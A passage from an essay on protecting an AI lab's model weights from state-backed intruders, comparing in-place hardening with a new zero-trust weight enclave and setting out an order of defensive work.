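Real labs are in both situations at once, because they have models worth stealing and are training better ones. For the current model, the first table is the better guide and hardening is urgent. The second table applies to a successor more than a year away, and the lab has a reason to start rebuilding now, even though that will do little to protect the current model.

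The age of the asset matters especially for weights because a lab can't cancel stolen weights the way Microsoft can cancel a stolen signing key. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Purges Dormant Azure Tenants, Rotates Keys to Prevent Repeat Nation-State Hack* reports that within about 18 months of starting its security programme, Microsoft had moved every signing key for its two main sign-on systems into special hardware or protected virtual machines, which replace the keys automatically. Once systems stop accepting an old key, a thief can no longer use a copy of it to forge logins. A lab whose weights are stolen can only train a better model, which gradually makes the stolen one less valuable.

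### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's largest omission is probably new intrusions. It treats the lab as safe once it has evicted one intruder, but others will keep trying. If a new one has a 1 percent chance of getting in each month, the chance of at least one intrusion during the 30 months after hardening is 26 percent, almost as high as the original *p*. This favours a fresh environment, which should have fewer ways in. The lab also can't stop hardening at month 6, because when defenders "close one path, attackers move to the next," as Microsoft writes of its own programme.

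Hardening an old network usually takes more than one round of work. TechTarget quotes Microsoft as saying it had completed "a full iteration" of checks on applications across its production and office systems, which removed 730,000 unused applications. By July 2026 Microsoft had removed 1.4 million in total. Some of the later ones may have fallen out of use after the first check, but a lab should still expect its first clean-up to miss things.

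However, hardening helps even against an intruder it fails to evict, which the calculation leaves out. Limits on outgoing data and on who can read the weights make theft harder for an undetected intruder. If such measures halve *h* from month 6 onwards, the risk with hardening alone falls from 17 to 14 percent. Some of the benefit also comes before month 6, whereas an unfinished building protects nothing. Peck and colleagues write that BeyondCorp took years but that each milestone brought benefits.

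Insiders weaken both plans. Hardening doesn't remove an employee who is secretly copying files, and he can enter the new environment with his own badge. The best defence against him is to give fewer people access to the weights, which favours a small new environment over a large one.

Lost research time is mainly a drawback of the fresh environment, because its restrictions are permanent. Hardening also interrupts research, as the labs' pauses in 2026 showed, but people can return to roughly their old way of working afterwards.

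New systems also contain undiscovered flaws. A configuration mistake could let in intruders who were never on the old network, and staff would have little experience of what normal activity looks like in the new environment. These risks favour hardening, at least for the first months after the new environment opens. Testing it with something less valuable before moving the important weights there would reduce the danger.

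The figures for doing both are probably too favourable, because they assume that an intruder's chance of surviving the move doesn't depend on whether they survived the clean-up. In practice, an intruder who avoids one is likely to be good at avoiding the other. In the worst case, every intruder who could get into the new environment would also have survived hardening, and the second table's 2 percent would rise to 4, the same as for the fresh environment alone.

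Finally, the intruder may have taken the weights before month 0, in which case neither plan can protect that model, although both can still protect the next one. The calculation also counts only the theft of weights. An intruder who wants to sabotage training or steal a page of notes about it can do harm long before month 18.

### A small enclave with zero trust around it

Doing both has the lowest risk in each table, but rebuilding an entire company would be slow and expensive. A lab could instead build a new enclave only for its most valuable weights and harden everything else in place on zero-trust lines. This is close to Microsoft's idea of a pristine forest, except that the enclave would hold a model instead of the most important users and data. Microsoft's treatment of its signing keys is a partial precedent. The company gave these small, very valuable assets new protection while cleaning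 up the much larger systems around them.

Model weights are easier to protect this way than most secrets. IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise several terabytes or pass them on in conversation, and moving that much data secretly is difficult. Thiergart and colleagues point out that a cap on outgoing data works only when the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. A lab would need other controls for a small model that produces a lot of text.

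Like the task force's Weight Enclaves, it would contain the weights of the lab's best unreleased model and every computer that needs direct access to them. It could need very many chips, so "small" refers to the software, the connections and the number of people with access. It would also need its own accounts and sign-on system, independent of the old directory.

Email, documents, ordinary code and less capable models would stay on the existing network, under zero trust. Intruders would still sometimes take over a laptop, but they would have fewer routes from it to the people who work on the enclave.

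#### The order of the work

The lab would start with measures that work against an intruder it has not found:

1. It finds and deletes unnecessary copies of the weights. The speaker in *Security* said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines and laptops. An enclave is of little use if a copy is still on one of them.
2. It limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the remaining copies. This should come before any clean-up that the intruder might notice, so that he can't respond by quickly copying everything.
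3. It hardens the rest of the network. Perry and colleagues advise resetting administrators' credentials first, along with accounts the intruder is known to have used and those that open sensitive systems. If the lab can't tell which accounts he has, it may have to reset everyone's.
4. Meanwhile, a separate team builds the enclave and checks what will go into it, using machines and accounts that have no connection to the old network.
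5. The lab trains its next important model inside the enclave, so that the weights never exist anywhere else.

The checking in the fourth step depends on working out when the intrusion began. Perry and colleagues suggest looking through old monitoring data for a sudden change that might mark the start of an attack, which would tell the lab at least how many recent backups to skip. But if the intruder has been inside for a long time, the lab may already have overwritten its last clean backup. It would then have to inspect the code itself, and *c* would be higher.

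For employees' laptops, the lab could choose machines that verify their own software each time they start. Perry and colleagues give Chromebooks as an example, and say that switching one off and on again returns it to a known good state. The lab will have to repeat the third step, and these machines would make that easier.

#### One experiment across the boundary

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the new model can spot mistakes in mathematical proofs. She writes the test program on her ordinary laptop. A colleague reviews it, and the lab tests and signs it before admitting it to the enclave. The program runs the model on 500 proofs and sends back a short table of scores.

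An intruder who controls her laptop can read her program and the scores. He can also change the program before the review and hope her colleague misses the change. But he can't copy the weights through her account, because she has no permission to read them and the enclave's outgoing connection is too slow to carry them unnoticed. On Google's system, by contrast, he could read anything she could.

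The lab has to decide how the program gets into the enclave and how the scores get out. The strictest version has no link to outside networks, so the engineer would have to work at a terminal inside a protected building. A less strict version would let her send programs from her laptop through an access proxy. This would be much more convenient, but it would give every intruder on the old network a permanent route to attack the enclave. An intruder could also ask the model questions in her name. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, since someone with enough of them can train an imitation. A lab that expects state spies should therefore accept the inconvenience of the strictest version for its best model, and could use the less strict version for the next tier down.

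Exceptions would need strict control. Peck and colleagues report that when some of Google's applications could not present a device certificate, Google temporarily let their traffic through the access proxy without one if it came from the new office network. Google reasoned that the device had already shown a certificate to join that network. This was a sensible compromise for office software, although it briefly made access depend partly on network location again. At the edge of an enclave, the same compromise could let in an intruder who had taken over any laptop in the building.

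#### Where the mixed design is weakest

Training methods remain the biggest gap, because most of this knowledge would be outside the enclave. RAND lists 44 ways to attack such knowledge, and suggests that most leading labs may already take the measures it recommends at the lower security levels, which are not meant to stop the strongest states. A foreign lab that stole the methods but not the weights would still need time and a great deal of computing to train its own model, but it might catch up.

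The enclave also stops protecting a model once the lab releases it through ordinary data centres. Thiergart and colleagues let each lab decide which models are dangerous enough to need an enclave, and a lab short of money will be tempted to decide that a profitable model doesn't need one.
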